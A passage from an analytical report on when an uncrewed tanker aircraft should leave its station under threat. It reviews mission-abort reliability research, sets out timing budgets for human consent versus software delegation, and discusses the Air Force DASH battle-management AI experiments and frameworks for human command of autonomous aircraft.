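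The correction is essential when the stakes are high. Suppose all four fighters from the earlier example would certainly ditch without fuel. At 80 each, plus the routine 2, *v* is 322. The uncorrected rule would keep the tanker on station even if the attack were certain to destroy it, which makes no sense because a destroyed tanker delivers no fuel. Under the corrected rule, the tanker leaves once *p* passes about 76 per cent.

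Another weakness is that the rule covers only one period. Suppose the fighters will arrive in twenty minutes. The next two periods are worth 2 each and the third is worth 18. The risk is 3 per cent in each period on station and a steady 1 per cent on the way out. Under the basic rule, the aircraft should leave at once, because 3 per cent is above the 2 per cent threshold. But leaving now is worth 99 on average, while staying for all three periods and then leaving is worth about 111. The calculation has to extend at least as far as the supported force's next serious need.

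The rule also assumes that the aircraft will leave at the end of the period whatever happens. In practice the patrol may turn for home after five minutes, and then the tanker needn't leave at all. Both simplifications bias the rule towards leaving. If the rule favours staying, then staying is the better choice on the numbers supplied, but a longer look ahead might reverse a recommendation to leave.

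The 80 for a fighter and its pilot is the hardest number to set, because it puts a value on a life. Some commanders will refuse to name one. They can instead set a minimum acceptable chance of survival and get as much support as possible without going below it. Any such minimum still implies a value for a life, but people can discuss it in an ordinary briefing. Much of the published research on abandoning missions takes this approach.

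### Research on aborting missions

Reliability engineers study a closely related choice, which they call mission abort. When something goes wrong during a job, a rule determines whether the machine continues or abandons the job and attempts to return safely. They call this attempt a rescue procedure, even if nobody comes to help.

Many papers trace the field to Myers, who analysed machines with spare parts in 2009. Such a machine has *n* parts and works as long as at least *k* of them do, like a four-engined aircraft that can fly on two. Karimi, Tavangar and Finkelstein (2025) report in *New Optimal Mission Abort Policies for Coherent Systems Using Signature* that Myers proved abort rules lower the overall chance of failure in these machines. They extend the idea to machines with more complicated layouts, which also abort the mission after a set number of parts have failed. The mission succeeds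 more often when the rule allows more failures before an abort.

Levitin, Xing and Dai (2024), in *A new self-adaptive mission aborting policy*, date research on when to abort a mission to the 1970s, citing work on abort planning for the Apollo Moon flights and on spare flight computers. They add that reliability researchers paid the problem much attention only from about 2018. *Optimal Mission Abort Policy for Systems Operating in a Random Environment* (2018) considered damage from outside the machine as well as faults within it. Its rule ends the mission at the *m*th damaging shock. Lowering *m* saves more machines but completes fewer missions.

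An aircraft that completes its task and returns counts towards both mission success probability and system survival probability, while one that abandons its task and returns counts only towards survival.

### What a higher survival standard costs

Levitin and colleagues work through the trade-off for a delivery drone that has to fly 10 kilometres in ten minutes. Bursts of electromagnetic interference hit it at random, at an unknown average rate between one and seven an hour. About 85 per cent of flights would meet no burst at the lowest rate, and about 31 per cent at the highest.

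Each burst, or shock, can destroy the drone's controls. The drone has a 92 per cent chance of surviving the first. Each shock it survives wears down its protective filter, so the chance falls to about 83 per cent for the second and 75 per cent for the third. Its chance of surviving all three is 57 per cent. If the drone aborts, it drops its payload, climbs to a height where shocks are less than half as frequent, and flies to the destination or an emergency landing place, whichever is closer.

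The first rule Levitin and colleagues test is based on the number of shocks. In its best form, the drone abandons the mission if the first shock comes early in the flight, when most of the exposure still lies ahead. If the first shock comes later, the drone continues to the end regardless of further shocks. The only setting left to choose is when "early" ends. They look for the cutoff at which the drone completes the most missions on average across all the possible shock rates, while still meeting a minimum survival probability at seven shocks an hour.

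The paper's second rule depends on how long the drone flies before the first shock. A long quiet spell suggests a low shock rate, so the drone carries on unless the second shock follows very quickly. A shorter quiet spell suggests a higher rate, so the drone will abort after a second shock over a longer stretch of the flight. The table gives the better of the two versions the paper tries.

| Required survival at the highest shock rate | The count rule aborts if the first shock comes in | Mission success, count rule | Mission success, adaptive rule |
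|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | the first 0.1% of the flight | 0.928 | 0.930 |
| 0.88 | the first 2.5% | 0.916 | 0.927 |
| 0.89 | the first 8.5% | 0.886 | 0.900 |
| 0.90 | the first 15.7% | 0.851 | 0.865 |
| 0.91 | the first 22.9% | 0.818 | 0.825 |

Under the count rule, raising the survival requirement from 0.87 to 0.91 cuts mission success by 11 percentage points, from 0.928 to 0.818. Survival rises by little more than 3 points, because it was already 0.877 at the loosest setting.

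In those figures, the last step, from 0.90 to 0.91, lowers success by 3.3 points and raises survival by 0.9 points. That step is worthwhile only if losing the drone is nearly four times as bad as failing to make the delivery. The true ratio is probably higher, because the survival gain applies at the worst shock rate, while the success figures are averages over all the shock rates. A commander who asks for one more point of survival may not realise how much support would be lost in exchange.

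The adaptive rule helps only slightly. Its largest advantage over the count rule is 0.014, while tightening the survival requirement from 0.89 to 0.90 lowers the result by 0.035 under either rule. Even the 0.014 is a little uncertain. The paper solves the same case twice with one version of the adaptive rule and gets 0.865 the first time and 0.858 the second, against 0.851 for the count rule, so the search for the best settings evidently doesn't always find them. The adaptive rule's lead grows as the shock rate becomes more uncertain, which is when a unit would most want it. On these results, though, a unit with limited time should work on choosing the survival requirement before adopting a more sophisticated rule.

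### When nobody can be sure what is wrong

In that model, the drone detects every shock, and all shocks are equally severe. Sun, Hu and Ye (2025), in *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring*, object that shocks are hard to define in practice and that their size often matters. They study a machine that can be healthy, defective or failed. Failure is immediately obvious, but the operators can only infer a defect from sensor readings that are sometimes wrong.

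The abort rule therefore depends on the probability that the machine is defective, given every reading so far. One alarm raises that probability somewhat, and several in a row raise it a lot. In the simplest version of the model, where the risk of each change of state stays constant over time, the best rule divides the mission into up to three stages.

1. Early in the mission there is a single threshold, and the machine should abort if the belief is above it.
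2. In the middle there may be a band. The machine should abort if the belief lies between a lower and an upper limit, and carry on if it is below the lower limit or above the upper one.
3. After a certain point it should never abort, whatever the sensors report.

Under the upper limit in the middle stage, even a machine that is almost certainly defective should carry on. Sun and colleagues explain that a rescue takes time, so a machine in very bad condition will probably fail on the way home as well. Aborting makes mission failure certain and does little for survival, while carrying on preserves some chance of completing the mission.

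The costs can be calculated for three levels of damage. In their drone example, Sun and colleagues set the cost of a failed mission at 2,000 and the cost of losing the drone at another 2,000. The chances of loss in the table are invented.

| Condition of the drone | Chance of loss if it aborts | Chance of loss if it finishes | Average cost of aborting | Average cost of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
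| Sound | 1% | 5% | 2,020 | 200 |
| Damaged | 20% | 80% | 2,400 | 3,200 |
| Close to failure | 90% | 92% | 3,800 | 3,680 |

Only the damaged drone should turn back, because the sound one doesn't need to and it is too late for turning back to do much good for the one close to failure. Sun and colleagues prove that if a rescue took no time, the upper limit would vanish and a single threshold would be enough.

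The last stage also comes from comparing the time needed to finish the mission with the time needed for the rescue. Near the end of a mission, finishing takes little longer than the rescue would, so aborting gives up the mission without avoiding much danger. The proof assumes that a defect never becomes less dangerous with time. Without that assumption, there may be no point after which aborting is always wrong. The paper also identifies an extreme case in which failing the mission is so much worse than losing the machine that aborting is never worthwhile.

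The basic formula for the tanker behaves similarly. If *r* and *r′* are both 90 per cent, leaving now saves only 10 of the tanker's 100 on average, while the two fighters' need for fuel is worth 18. So the tanker should keep pumping if it can transfer the fuel before the attack arrives. Someone watching a display might well think the software was faulty when its advice changed from "leave" to "stay" as the danger grew. Software that follows such a rule needs to show how likely the aircraft is to escape, as well as how likely an attack is.

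Sun and colleagues tested their rule on a simulated drone that inspects power lines. The drone flies for 25 minutes to reach the lines and inspects them for 135 minutes. Every minute, the rule determines whether it continues or goes home, which takes up to 25 minutes. The researchers made defects and failures more common than they really are, because otherwise most simulated flights would have ended without incident, making the rules hard to compare.

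Over 10,000 simulated missions, the new rule completed 68.1 per cent and lost the drone in 18.8 per cent. A simpler rule, which aborts after a set number of warnings, completed 66.8 per cent and lost the drone in 19.8 per cent. The simpler rule's average cost was about 5 per cent higher. The gap widened to about 16 per cent when some defects led to failure quickly and others slowly, because the simpler rule did not account for the difference.

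These gains are probably close to the best case, because the researchers gave their rule an accurate description of how the simulated drone fails. Nobody has such a description of an enemy's behaviour. The method does suit an aircraft with a modest onboard computer, because the heavy calculation, which took nearly six hours in the main example, happens beforehand. After that, the drone only has to look up the answer.

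### Where the models fit an aircraft on station

Most abort models assume that a task either succeeds or fails, as with a delivery drone that delivers nothing if it turns back one minute before it arrives. But a surveillance aircraft that leaves after five hours of a six-hour flight has already sent back most of its pictures. The main reason for the final "never abort" stage therefore doesn't apply, because no reward depends on completing the flight. The value of staying at any moment depends on the support the aircraft has yet to provide.

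Sun and colleagues point out that a factory machine earns something for every hour it runs, and that models of when to repair it usually treat the repair time as negligible. An aircraft on station also earns its value by the hour, but like the drone, it has a long and dangerous trip home. A model of when it should leave therefore needs the hourly value from the maintenance models and the trip home from the drone models. The basic rule at the start of this section includes both in a crude form.

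An extension by Sun and colleagues is closer to support work. Their drone carries out three tasks in a row, worth 500, 300 and 200 in their example, and if it aborts it forfeits only those it hasn't finished. A tanker with four fighters to refuel could be modelled the same way, with one task for each fighter. Once the first two had their fuel, less would depend on the tanker, so it should withdraw more readily. Refuelling the fighter with the least fuel first would remove the largest penalty early, so the tanker could leave sooner and forfeit less.

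A tanker is still at risk after it finishes its task. The delivery model assumes that the drone survives once it reaches its destination. *Optimizing time-varying performance and mission aborting policy in resource constrained missions* (Levitin, Xing and Dai, 2024) drops that assumption for a reconnaissance drone with limited energy, which has to fly home whether or not it completes its task. If it flies out faster, it spends less time exposed to shocks but has less energy left for the return, and if it uses too much it can't get back. Some tankers can also burn the fuel they carry for others, so every tonne passed to a fighter may leave a tonne less for a long detour around a threat. In the basic rule, that raises *r′*.

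Withdrawal can be temporary, since an aircraft that answers a SLIDE call is meant to return. *Multi-attempt missions with multiple rescue options* (Levitin, Xing and Dai, 2024) models a drone that can abort, recover and try again until it runs out of time or permitted attempts. The drone can also choose between escape options that differ in speed, danger and cost. This is much closer to a controller's choice between moving a tanker back and sending it home.

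But in the model, each new attempt starts from the beginning, with a drone as good as new and no time spent preparing it. By the time a tanker returns to its station, both it and the fighters it left have used fuel, and the attackers may still be there. A planner using the model would have to add all of that. Still, an early withdrawal does less harm if the tanker can return, because the force loses perhaps half an hour of support instead of a whole day's.

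### Several aircraft

*Mathematical modelling of mission-abort policies*, a 2023 review by Rodrigues, Cavalcante and colleagues, found that the models typically describe one system with one target. The gaps it listed included missions with several systems, practical applications and demonstration software. Researchers have since added more models with several systems, and one of the newest deals with a problem that support aircraft could easily have.

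*Optimal mission abort policy for the heterogeneous two-component system* (Levitin and Finkelstein, 2026) is about two machines that can't both be rescued at the same time. The motivating case is a pair of cargo drones, either of which can complete the delivery. A drone that aborts has to descend to a low altitude, where a technician steers it past obstacles to a landing place. There is only one control station, so if the first drone is already descending when the second gets into trouble, the second has to continue the mission while it waits.

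The best rule for each drone then depends on the other. As one drone becomes more valuable, its rule gets more cautious and its partner's gets riskier, so that one of them still completes the mission. When the drones are identical, a slower rescue makes both rules riskier, because a long escape is less likely to succeed and keeps the other drone waiting. The numerical results are for two computer programs that process sensitive data while hackers attack their servers, with one channel for moving the data to safety. In some of those cases, the best plan never withdraws one of the programs. The effects should run in the same direction for aircraft, but the numerical values won't apply.

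Two uncrewed tankers could share a single escort or a single operator to guide them out. If their thresholds were calculated separately, both would leave together, and one would have no escort or operator. A joint plan could send the more valuable tanker home early and keep the other on station to serve the fighters. It would also prevent the opposite mistake, in which each tanker's software assumes that the other will stay. The value *v* of one tanker depends on whether the other is still there. If a second tanker can refuel the two fighters in the earlier example, the first one's *v* falls from 18 back towards 2, and its threshold falls too.

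Levitin and Finkelstein also provide a useful check before take-off. They add up the average losses under the best available rule and compare them with the loss from not doing the mission. If the average losses are greater, the machines shouldn't set out. A commander who keeps having to withdraw aircraft from the same station could make the same comparison and move the station.

### An enemy who chooses when to attack

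None of the models above includes an opponent who reacts to the rule. Shocks arrive at random, at a rate that doesn't depend on what the machine does. Even the hackers in Levitin and Finkelstein's model attack at random times, although an attack is more likely to succeed if earlier ones have taught them something about the server. Random timing is a reasonable assumption for interference from power lines or wear in an engine, but not for a fighter pilot who can see the tanker on radar.

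The adaptive rule can go wrong because it treats a long quiet spell as a sign of low danger, which makes the aircraft more likely to continue. An enemy who knew this could stay quiet for an hour and then attack in force. A quiet spell that suggests a low risk of interference might mean that a missile crew is waiting for the aircraft to come closer. An enemy can also exploit a cautious rule by faking an attack to drive the aircraft away, as a later section discusses.

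The "never abort" stage has a similar weakness. If an aircraft completes the last part of its task regardless of warnings, an observant enemy will learn to attack then. A tanker is especially exposed while a fighter is connected to it, since both have to fly predictably. If the tanker's rule forbids it to break off during refuelling, the enemy knows for a few minutes what the tanker will do.

The commander can still use the basic formula against such an enemy, but *p* now depends partly on the withdrawal rule, whereas in the abort models the danger is independent of the rule. For example, a tanker may have always left whenever a fighter came within a certain distance, and never have been attacked. Its record would give a very low *p*, and using that figure in the formula would justify a longer stay. But if the commander then relaxes the rule, the enemy gains a target it didn't have before,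 and the old figure no longer applies. A unit that changes its withdrawal rule should therefore assume that its threat estimates are immediately out of date.

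## Deciding who gives the order to withdraw

A withdrawal threshold protects the aircraft only if a person or software compares it with the current danger and turns the aircraft round. For the hypothetical tanker, the remote pilot, the air battle manager, the commander of the four fighters or the onboard software could do this. The people who know most about what would be lost by withdrawing tend to take longest to reach. The software can act soonest but has the least information about those losses.

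### The four candidates

The remote pilot can see the tanker's fuel, position and sensor data on a screen and can turn the aircraft with one command. But both the information and the command are slightly out of date when they arrive. An Air & Space Forces Magazine article on a framework from the Mitchell Institute, an American airpower think tank, describes how sensor data travels to the operators, who assess it, choose an action and send an instruction back. The pilot may also know little about the fighters beyond the refuelling schedule.

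The air battle manager sees both the threat and the aircraft that need fuel. In its podcast *Aerospace Advantage*, the Mitchell Institute describes battle management as getting forces to the right place at the right time "while avoiding undue risk", which almost describes the withdrawal decision. It also warns that America's battle management force lacks capacity. The institute's *Reclaiming Air Superiority* (2025) points out that fighters rely on the same people. An attack that threatens the tanker is therefore likely to come when the battle manager is busiest.

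The commander of the supported force knows best what the fuel is worth, but is a poor choice to decide when the tanker should withdraw. The commander's own pilots benefit if the tanker stays, while everyone who needs it later is affected if it is lost. It makes more sense for the commander to supply the value of the support, *v* in the earlier formula, and for somebody else to weigh it against the possible loss of the aircraft.

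The times in this table are invented, like those in the worked example that follows.

| Candidate | Best informed about | Often lacks | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote pilot | The tanker's condition and sensors | The wider battle, the fighters' fuel | 30 seconds |
| Air battle manager | Threats and friendly aircraft across the area | Faults on the tanker, free time | 45 seconds once the pilot calls |
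| Supported commander | Who needs fuel and how badly | Other units' claims on the tanker | Several minutes |
| Onboard software | Whatever its sensors and data links report | Anything nobody has sent it | Almost none |

If knowledge were the only consideration, the battle manager should decide. That also fits the Air Force doctrine of leaving decisions to the lowest level capable of carrying out the plan, but the battle manager may not have time to make the decision.

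### Two minutes of warning

Suppose the tanker's sensors pick up a fast aircraft, and the tanker has to be flying away within 120 seconds to have a good chance of escaping. The software needs 20 seconds to classify the contact as a threat, and the turn takes 30, which leaves 70 seconds in between. What happens in that time depends on the arrangement for ordering the withdrawal.

| Step | By consent | Unless vetoed | Delegated |
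|---|---|---|---|
| Software classifies the threat | 20 s | 20 s | 20 s |
| Signal goes to the pilot and back | 2 s | | |
| Pilot notices and takes in the warning | 30 s | | |
| Pilot consults the battle manager | 45 s | | |
| Software waits for a veto | | 15 s | |
| Tanker turns away | 30 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| Total | 127 s | 65 s | 50 s |

Withdrawal by consent takes 127 seconds, which is seven seconds too slow, even though nobody makes a mistake or wastes time. The pilot and the battle manager account for 75 of those seconds. The satellite link accounts for only two, though people often blame it for the slowness of remote control.

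The pilot in this example needs 30 seconds to take in a warning but has only 15 to object, so the veto arrangement is less comfortable than its 65 seconds suggests. The tanker will have started its turn before the pilot understands why. A unit that chose these settings would have delegated the decision while believing that a person was supervising.

A longer veto window would fix that. Classification takes 20 seconds and the turn takes 30, which leaves 70. If the window lasts all 70 seconds, the pilot has 38 to decide after allowing for the signal delay and the time needed to take in the warning. That is enough for a considered objection, but not for a 45-second consultation. It also uses up the whole safety margin, so a slow classification would make the tanker late. A 50-second window would leave the pilot 18 seconds to decide and keep 20 in reserve.

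The choice of arrangement matters only when the tanker has between 50 and 127 seconds of warning. With less, it can't get away under any of the three arrangements, and with more, it can get away under all of them. In the report's first example, the unidentified aircraft needed fifteen minutes to reach the tanker, ample time for the pilot, the battle manager and the fighters' commander to talk it over. A unit should therefore estimate how much warning it usually gets before arguing about autonomy, because delegation may not help in most of its cases.

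It can also gain warning time by moving the station back. If the attacker closes at 300 metres a second, moving it about two kilometres adds the missing seven seconds, but the fighters then have to fly slightly farther to refuel.

### Saving time while keeping the person

The longest delay in getting consent is the 45-second consultation, and most of it can happen before take-off. The pilot and the battle manager could agree in advance to use the thresholds calculated earlier, so that the tanker leaves at a 2 per cent risk during routine support and at 18 per cent when two fighters are short of fuel. They would also agree who may change those figures during the flight. The pilot would then only have to check which situation applies and approve the withdrawal. This would cut the total delay from 127 seconds to 82, and a person would still make the decision.

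A withdrawal threshold agreed in advance resembles an advance care directive, in which a patient states which treatments to give or withhold if they can no longer answer. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that Devitt borrowed the idea for autonomous weapons in 2023. Devitt's "advance control directives" would list the actions a machine may take in a range of foreseeable situations. A withdrawal threshold is a modest example, with the advantage that the people who agreed it can still step in while the link works.

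The next step is to shorten the 30 seconds the pilot needs to take in a warning. If the battle manager reports unusual activity at an enemy airfield, the pilot can put other work aside and watch the tanker. If this cuts the 30 seconds to 10, the total is 62 seconds, slightly quicker than the veto arrangement in the table. This works only for as long as the pilot can stay alert with nothing happening, and the pilot cannot watch the other tankers at the same time.

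A third way is for the software to start a SLIDE without waiting for approval, moving the tanker back while it continues its mission. The pilot and battle manager decide during the turn whether the tanker should keep moving back. If they judge the threat harmless, it returns having lost a few minutes. The software should not do this while a fighter is connected to the tanker, because an unexpected turn could cause a collision.

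All these totals assume that the pilot responds in the usual time. If a pilot takes in the warning within 30 seconds nine times out of ten but needs 90 seconds the tenth time, the 82-second plan takes 142 seconds that time and fails. A planner should base the time budget on slow responses rather than average ones, using figures from tests with operators, which the next section covers.

Having one pilot oversee several aircraft causes the same problem. Suppose one pilot oversees three tankers and an attack threatens all of them at once. If thresholds are agreed beforehand and the pilot spends 30 seconds on each aircraft in turn, the first tanker is flying away after 82 seconds, the second after 112, and the third after 142, which is too late. On these numbers, one pilot can oversee at most two tankers when withdrawal requires the pilot's consent.

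### Software that helps the battle manager decide

Consultation would also go faster if the battle manager had a good set of options ready. The US Air Force has been testing software for this in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In the third, held in Las Vegas in September 2025, the Air Force compared plans from six companies' AI tools with those of American, Canadian and British personnel. Some of the problems, such as rerouting aircraft after damage to their home base, resembled a tanker withdrawal.

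Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce their plans, and evaluators judged 48 per cent of the plans viable. The software was up to 90 per cent faster, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable. Even at that speed, planning would take nearly two minutes, which is all the warning the tanker has. However, the U.S. Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management* gives the software's time as "tens of seconds", and the U.S. Department of War reports that tools in the previous experiment took less than ten seconds.

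Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately taken the human participants outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no background in electronic warfare. The participants forgot parts of the roughly 20 pages of briefing documents, while the software retained them all. The company behind the best tool had also reworked all the data so that its software could read it. None of the six tools was ready for operations, and generating options is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's scheme.

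So the 48 per cent is a poor guide to how well an experienced battle manager would handle a familiar tanker problem. The more useful finding for withdrawal is that software can prepare options quickly when people have cleaned up its data in advance, though the quality of those options still varies. In the previous experiment, 70 per cent of one tool's recommendations were valid, and a battle manager with 45 seconds can't easily tell which ones are wrong. The Department of War says a single adjustment would have raised the valid share above 90 per cent.

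Too many options can also be a problem. Two of the companies in that experiment each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Nobody can read 300 plans for one tanker, so the software has to choose which few to display, and the person who approves one relies on that selection.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, set out a method for finding such problems at the design stage. They draw the human's decision cycle beside the machine's, mark each point where information passes between the two, and ask what could go wrong there. Their example is a hypothetical air traffic control assistant that recommends a landing order. They based it on an incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft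 with a fuel emergency.

Withdrawal by consent would fail if the recommendation kept changing or took the operator too long to understand, which are two of the failures they identify. Either failure can lead an operator to ignore the software, which they call disuse, or to accept its advice without understanding it, which they call misuse. An operator who approves every withdrawal without reading the recommendation delays the aircraft without checking the decision.

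The changing recommendation is fairly easy to fix. If the tanker's threshold is 18 per cent and the risk estimate moves between 17 and 19, the display will alternate between "stay" and "leave". The designers can instead have it recommend leaving at 18 per cent and staying again only when the estimate drops below, say, 12. Engineers call this gap hysteresis, and household thermostats use it to avoid switching the heating on and off every minute. With this gap, the tanker will sometimes stay away a little longer than the latest estimate justifies. Larwood and colleagues also suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance, which could catch a pilot who has started approving everything.

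### A working case of consent

Lockheed Martin has demonstrated most of this sequence with real aircraft, although the reason to withdraw was low fuel rather than an enemy. In December, the company announced that its Skunk Works division had run the test with two small drones, a Stalker XE and an Alta X (Lockheed Martin, 2025). The team simulated several kinds of fuel problem on the Stalker. Within seconds, software in the ground control system produced new plans and showed them to the operator, who could discuss the options with a chat assistant. After the operator picked one, the software gave the Stalker's tasks to the Alta X and ordered the Stalker back to base.

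This is withdrawal by consent, because the Stalker turned for home only after a person had chosen. That choice also assigned its work to another aircraft, a step the time budget leaves out. For a supported force, the reassignment matters more than the speed of the planning. If the fighters' second tanker is already on its way when the first one leaves, they lose much less from the withdrawal.

The account comes from the manufacturer's press release, which doesn't give the number of runs, any failures or the time the operator took to choose. A planner would most want the operator's time, since people rather than software took up most of the 127 seconds. Fuel is also an easier trigger than a threat, because a gauge measures it fairly exactly, it falls at a predictable rate, and no enemy is trying to falsify the reading. The planning software ran on the ground, so this version would not help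 an aircraft that had lost its link.

Lockheed Martin says the arrangement let the operator stay focused on other duties. The control point was also managing a ground vehicle in Kansas. Companies and air forces expect to make one person responsible for several machines, which can lengthen a response from 30 seconds to 90.

### The case for delegating the decision

The obvious argument for delegation is speed. In the worked example, delegation is 32 seconds faster than consent with an agreed threshold, the best simple version of consent, so it would save tankers that get between 50 and 82 seconds of warning.

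Jamming strengthens the argument, because a tanker that needs approval to withdraw can't get it once the link is down. Hepworth and colleagues, who work at Australian universities and RAND Australia, make a broader version of this point. Many governments and campaigners want "meaningful human control" over military machines, which Hepworth and colleagues take to mean that a person directly oversees the system and can intervene. They object that constant oversight needs a constant connection, which the enemy can attack. They propose "meaningful human command" instead, in which a commander states the mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and a tested and certified machine works out how to achieve that purpose.

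The model is mission command, the practice by which Western armies tell junior officers what to achieve and let them decide how. The paper considers which parts of it apply to machines. Mutual trust doesn't apply, since a machine can't trust anybody. According to the paper, software can still accept risk, because it can put a number on each risk and follow a set limit. This is only partly true of withdrawal. Software can estimate the chance of losing a tanker, but people have to decide beforehand whether four pilots are worth that chance.

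The third argument is about staffing. According to the Mitchell Institute's framework in Air & Space Forces Magazine, keeping a single remotely piloted aircraft on station around the clock takes some 200 people and a continuous high-bandwidth link. A force that wants many more aircraft can't staff them all that way. The Institute instead expects human flight leaders to be "on the loop", stepping in only when necessary. *Autonomous Functions of Unmanned Aircraft with Artificial Intelligence* (Hetherington, 2021), a US Air Force major's thesis at an Army staff college, also recommended giving priority to aircraft with a human on the loop, with 2035 as the planning date.

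How many aircraft one person can supervise depends on the task. Greg Search, an Air Force test pilot, previously evaluated other pilots on the MQ-9 and was the first in the service to operate the YFQ-42A, an uncrewed fighter. In *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026), he says he can manage one aircraft when landing it with a joystick, but thinks one person could supervise hundreds patrolling fixed areas. A fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy, however, might be free to give an accompanying drone only one instruction every five minutes.

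That last figure nearly rules out relying on the pilot's consent when warning is short. With the threshold agreed in advance, the tanker can wait 68 seconds for the pilot's attention. If the pilot looks up once every 300 seconds and the threat appears at a random moment, the next look falls within those 68 seconds less than a quarter of the time. A fighter pilot in that position can't protect the tanker by approving its withdrawal, so someone else or the software has to give the order.

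Search proposes that the Air Force write a new manual for people who command autonomous aircraft. The manual would cover every aircraft that uses the same control software. It would rate tasks by how hard they are for the software rather than for a human pilot, express risk as a probability, and include the operator's spare attention as an input. A withdrawal that can safely wait for the operator's consent when the operator is at a quiet ground station would then get a higher risk rating when the operator is in a fighter.

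### Delegation without improvisation

Search is mainly concerned with "machine behavior that is both correct and unexpected". In one test flight, software had to hold a set height and speed inside a marked area but could choose which way to turn. It made an inappropriate turn, so he ordered a heading that the team had planned beforehand. That was sensible in a test, but he argues that in combat, operators who reject everything they don't understand will lose the ingenuity that makes such software worth buying.

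A tanker that suddenly turns for home may have detected an attacker that the operator missed, or its software may be faulty. An operator who can veto withdrawals and distrusts surprises will cancel good withdrawals along with bad ones. The software's warning should therefore explain the withdrawal by stating what it has detected, the estimated risk and the threshold in force.

Ingenuity is less useful in deciding when to leave than Search suggests. The four fighters plan their fuel on the assumption that the tanker will be there unless certain things happen. If nobody can predict when it will leave, they have to carry a larger reserve on every flight. Ingenuity is more useful in choosing the tanker's route out, which hardly affects the fighters.

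The Mitchell Institute's framework ranges from level 1, with very little automation, to level 5, with full autonomy. Up to level 3, the aircraft follows rules set in advance and does its tasks exactly as prescribed. At levels 4 and 5, its behaviour is "logical, but not always predictable", and it may leave some tasks undone. Delegating withdrawal doesn't require level 4. A fixed rule, such as "leave when the estimated risk passes 18 per cent", delegates the decision completely, and the fighters can still predict the result provided that they receive the same estimate. A unit can therefore get the 50-second response that delegation allows without accepting an aircraft that sets its own criteria for withdrawing.

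### What the software may not know

The best argument against delegating the withdrawal decision is that the software may compare the danger with the wrong threshold. If it has no record that two fighters need fuel, it applies the routine threshold of 2 per cent instead of 18 per cent and may strand both pilots.

A short message could prevent this, since it only has to include whether anyone is depending on the tanker and until when. But a designer has to decide what the software should assume when the last message is out of date. By the earlier formula, at a risk of 5 per cent, leaving when the fighters do need fuel loses about 13 units of value, on the scale where the tanker is worth 100. Staying when they don't need it loses about 3, so the software should assume that they do. At a risk of 15 per cent the losses are reversed, about 3 for leaving by mistake and 13 for staying by mistake.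 If the two situations are equally likely, the tanker should leave when the risk reaches about 10 per cent.

Even a perfect message covers only the needs that someone thought to include. A phone call is worth the 45 seconds it takes when the battle manager may know of others, such as a damaged aircraft heading for the tanker or a rescue helicopter that will need the fighters overhead for longer than planned.

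The other common objection is that if the tanker withdraws autonomously and two pilots ditch, it may be unclear who is responsible. Hepworth and colleagues reject the idea of a "responsibility gap". They argue that "a chain of responsibility is always present" because people decide to build, test, approve and send out every such machine. Search is less confident about the practical side. He wants written guidance on what an operator is answerable for as conditions change, and warns that without it crews will have no reason to take responsibility for these aircraft.

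The two positions are compatible, because there may always be a chain even when an investigator can't say which link failed. In the tanker's case, the failure could lie with the senior officer who set the acceptable risk, the staff who turned it into a threshold, the battle manager who didn't report the fighters' fuel state, the engineers who wrote the classifier, or the pilot, who had 15 seconds to object and needed 30. Blaming the pilot would be easy but unfair. A unit can avoid much of this problem by naming one person before the flight to be responsible for each input, and by having the aircraft record the values it used. Requiring the pilot's consent doesn't remove the problem, since a pilot who approves a bad recommendation after a few seconds' thought is nominally responsible but had little chance to do better.

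### Does it help that nobody fires a weapon?

Many people who would never let software choose a target are comfortable letting it choose a course. The War Zone's *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say* reports an example from November 2022. Major General Scott Jobe, then in charge of plans and requirements at Air Combat Command, thought automatic routing and fuel planning were already "pretty good", but he said of lethal force, "I'm not going to have this robot go out and just start shooting things." The generals expected people to keep the final say on weapons for the foreseeable future, and possibly on non-lethal actions that could seriously endanger bystanders.

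The Mitchell Institute's framework divides decisions between humans and aircraft in much the same way. It sorts an autonomous aircraft's work into Core (flying and navigating), Mission (such as using sensors and weapons) and Teaming (working with other aircraft). Core includes avoiding threats, bad weather and collisions. Human leaders would still have to consent to any use of weapons.

Classing withdrawal as navigation is reasonable for an aircraft on its own. A surveillance drone steers round a missile battery much as it would steer round a thunderstorm. But a tanker that avoids a threat by going home also ends its mission and breaks up the team. Its withdrawal therefore belongs under all three of the framework's headings, and a designer who classes it only as navigation may overlook the aircraft that were waiting for fuel.

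*How AI And Supervised Autonomy Will Change Combat*, a General Atomics account in Mobility Engineering Technology, gives people a larger role. In its imagined battle, drones flying ahead of the main force detect two enemy fighters, identify the type, alert every human pilot in the area and ask what to do. The pilots consult their orders, the rules of engagement or a higher authority, and then might pull back, switch on more sensors or authorise the drones to fire. The company calls this "supervised autonomy" and wants people to keep authority over weapons and "other important mission events".

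In that scenario, the pilots decide whether to move their own aircraft back. It is unclear from the account whether the drones in front may leave on their own, or whether their departure would count as an important event. General Atomics also sells the aircraft and software it describes. Still, the account lists withdrawal alongside opening fire as a decision that drones should refer to a person when there is time.

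Hetherington's thesis also departs from the usual division of work between people and machines. It recommends fully autonomous munitions alongside aircraft that a person supervises, so the most autonomous system it recommends is a weapon. This is one student's opinion, but it shows that military officers don't divide the work by lethality alone.

The claim that withdrawal is easy to delegate because it isn't lethal is partly right. Leaving station doesn't involve choosing a person to kill, and a controller can often reverse it, unlike a missile strike. The people at risk also belong to the same force, so unlike bystanders near a target, they can know the rule in advance, carry extra fuel and help set the threshold. These are good reasons to control withdrawal less tightly than weapons.

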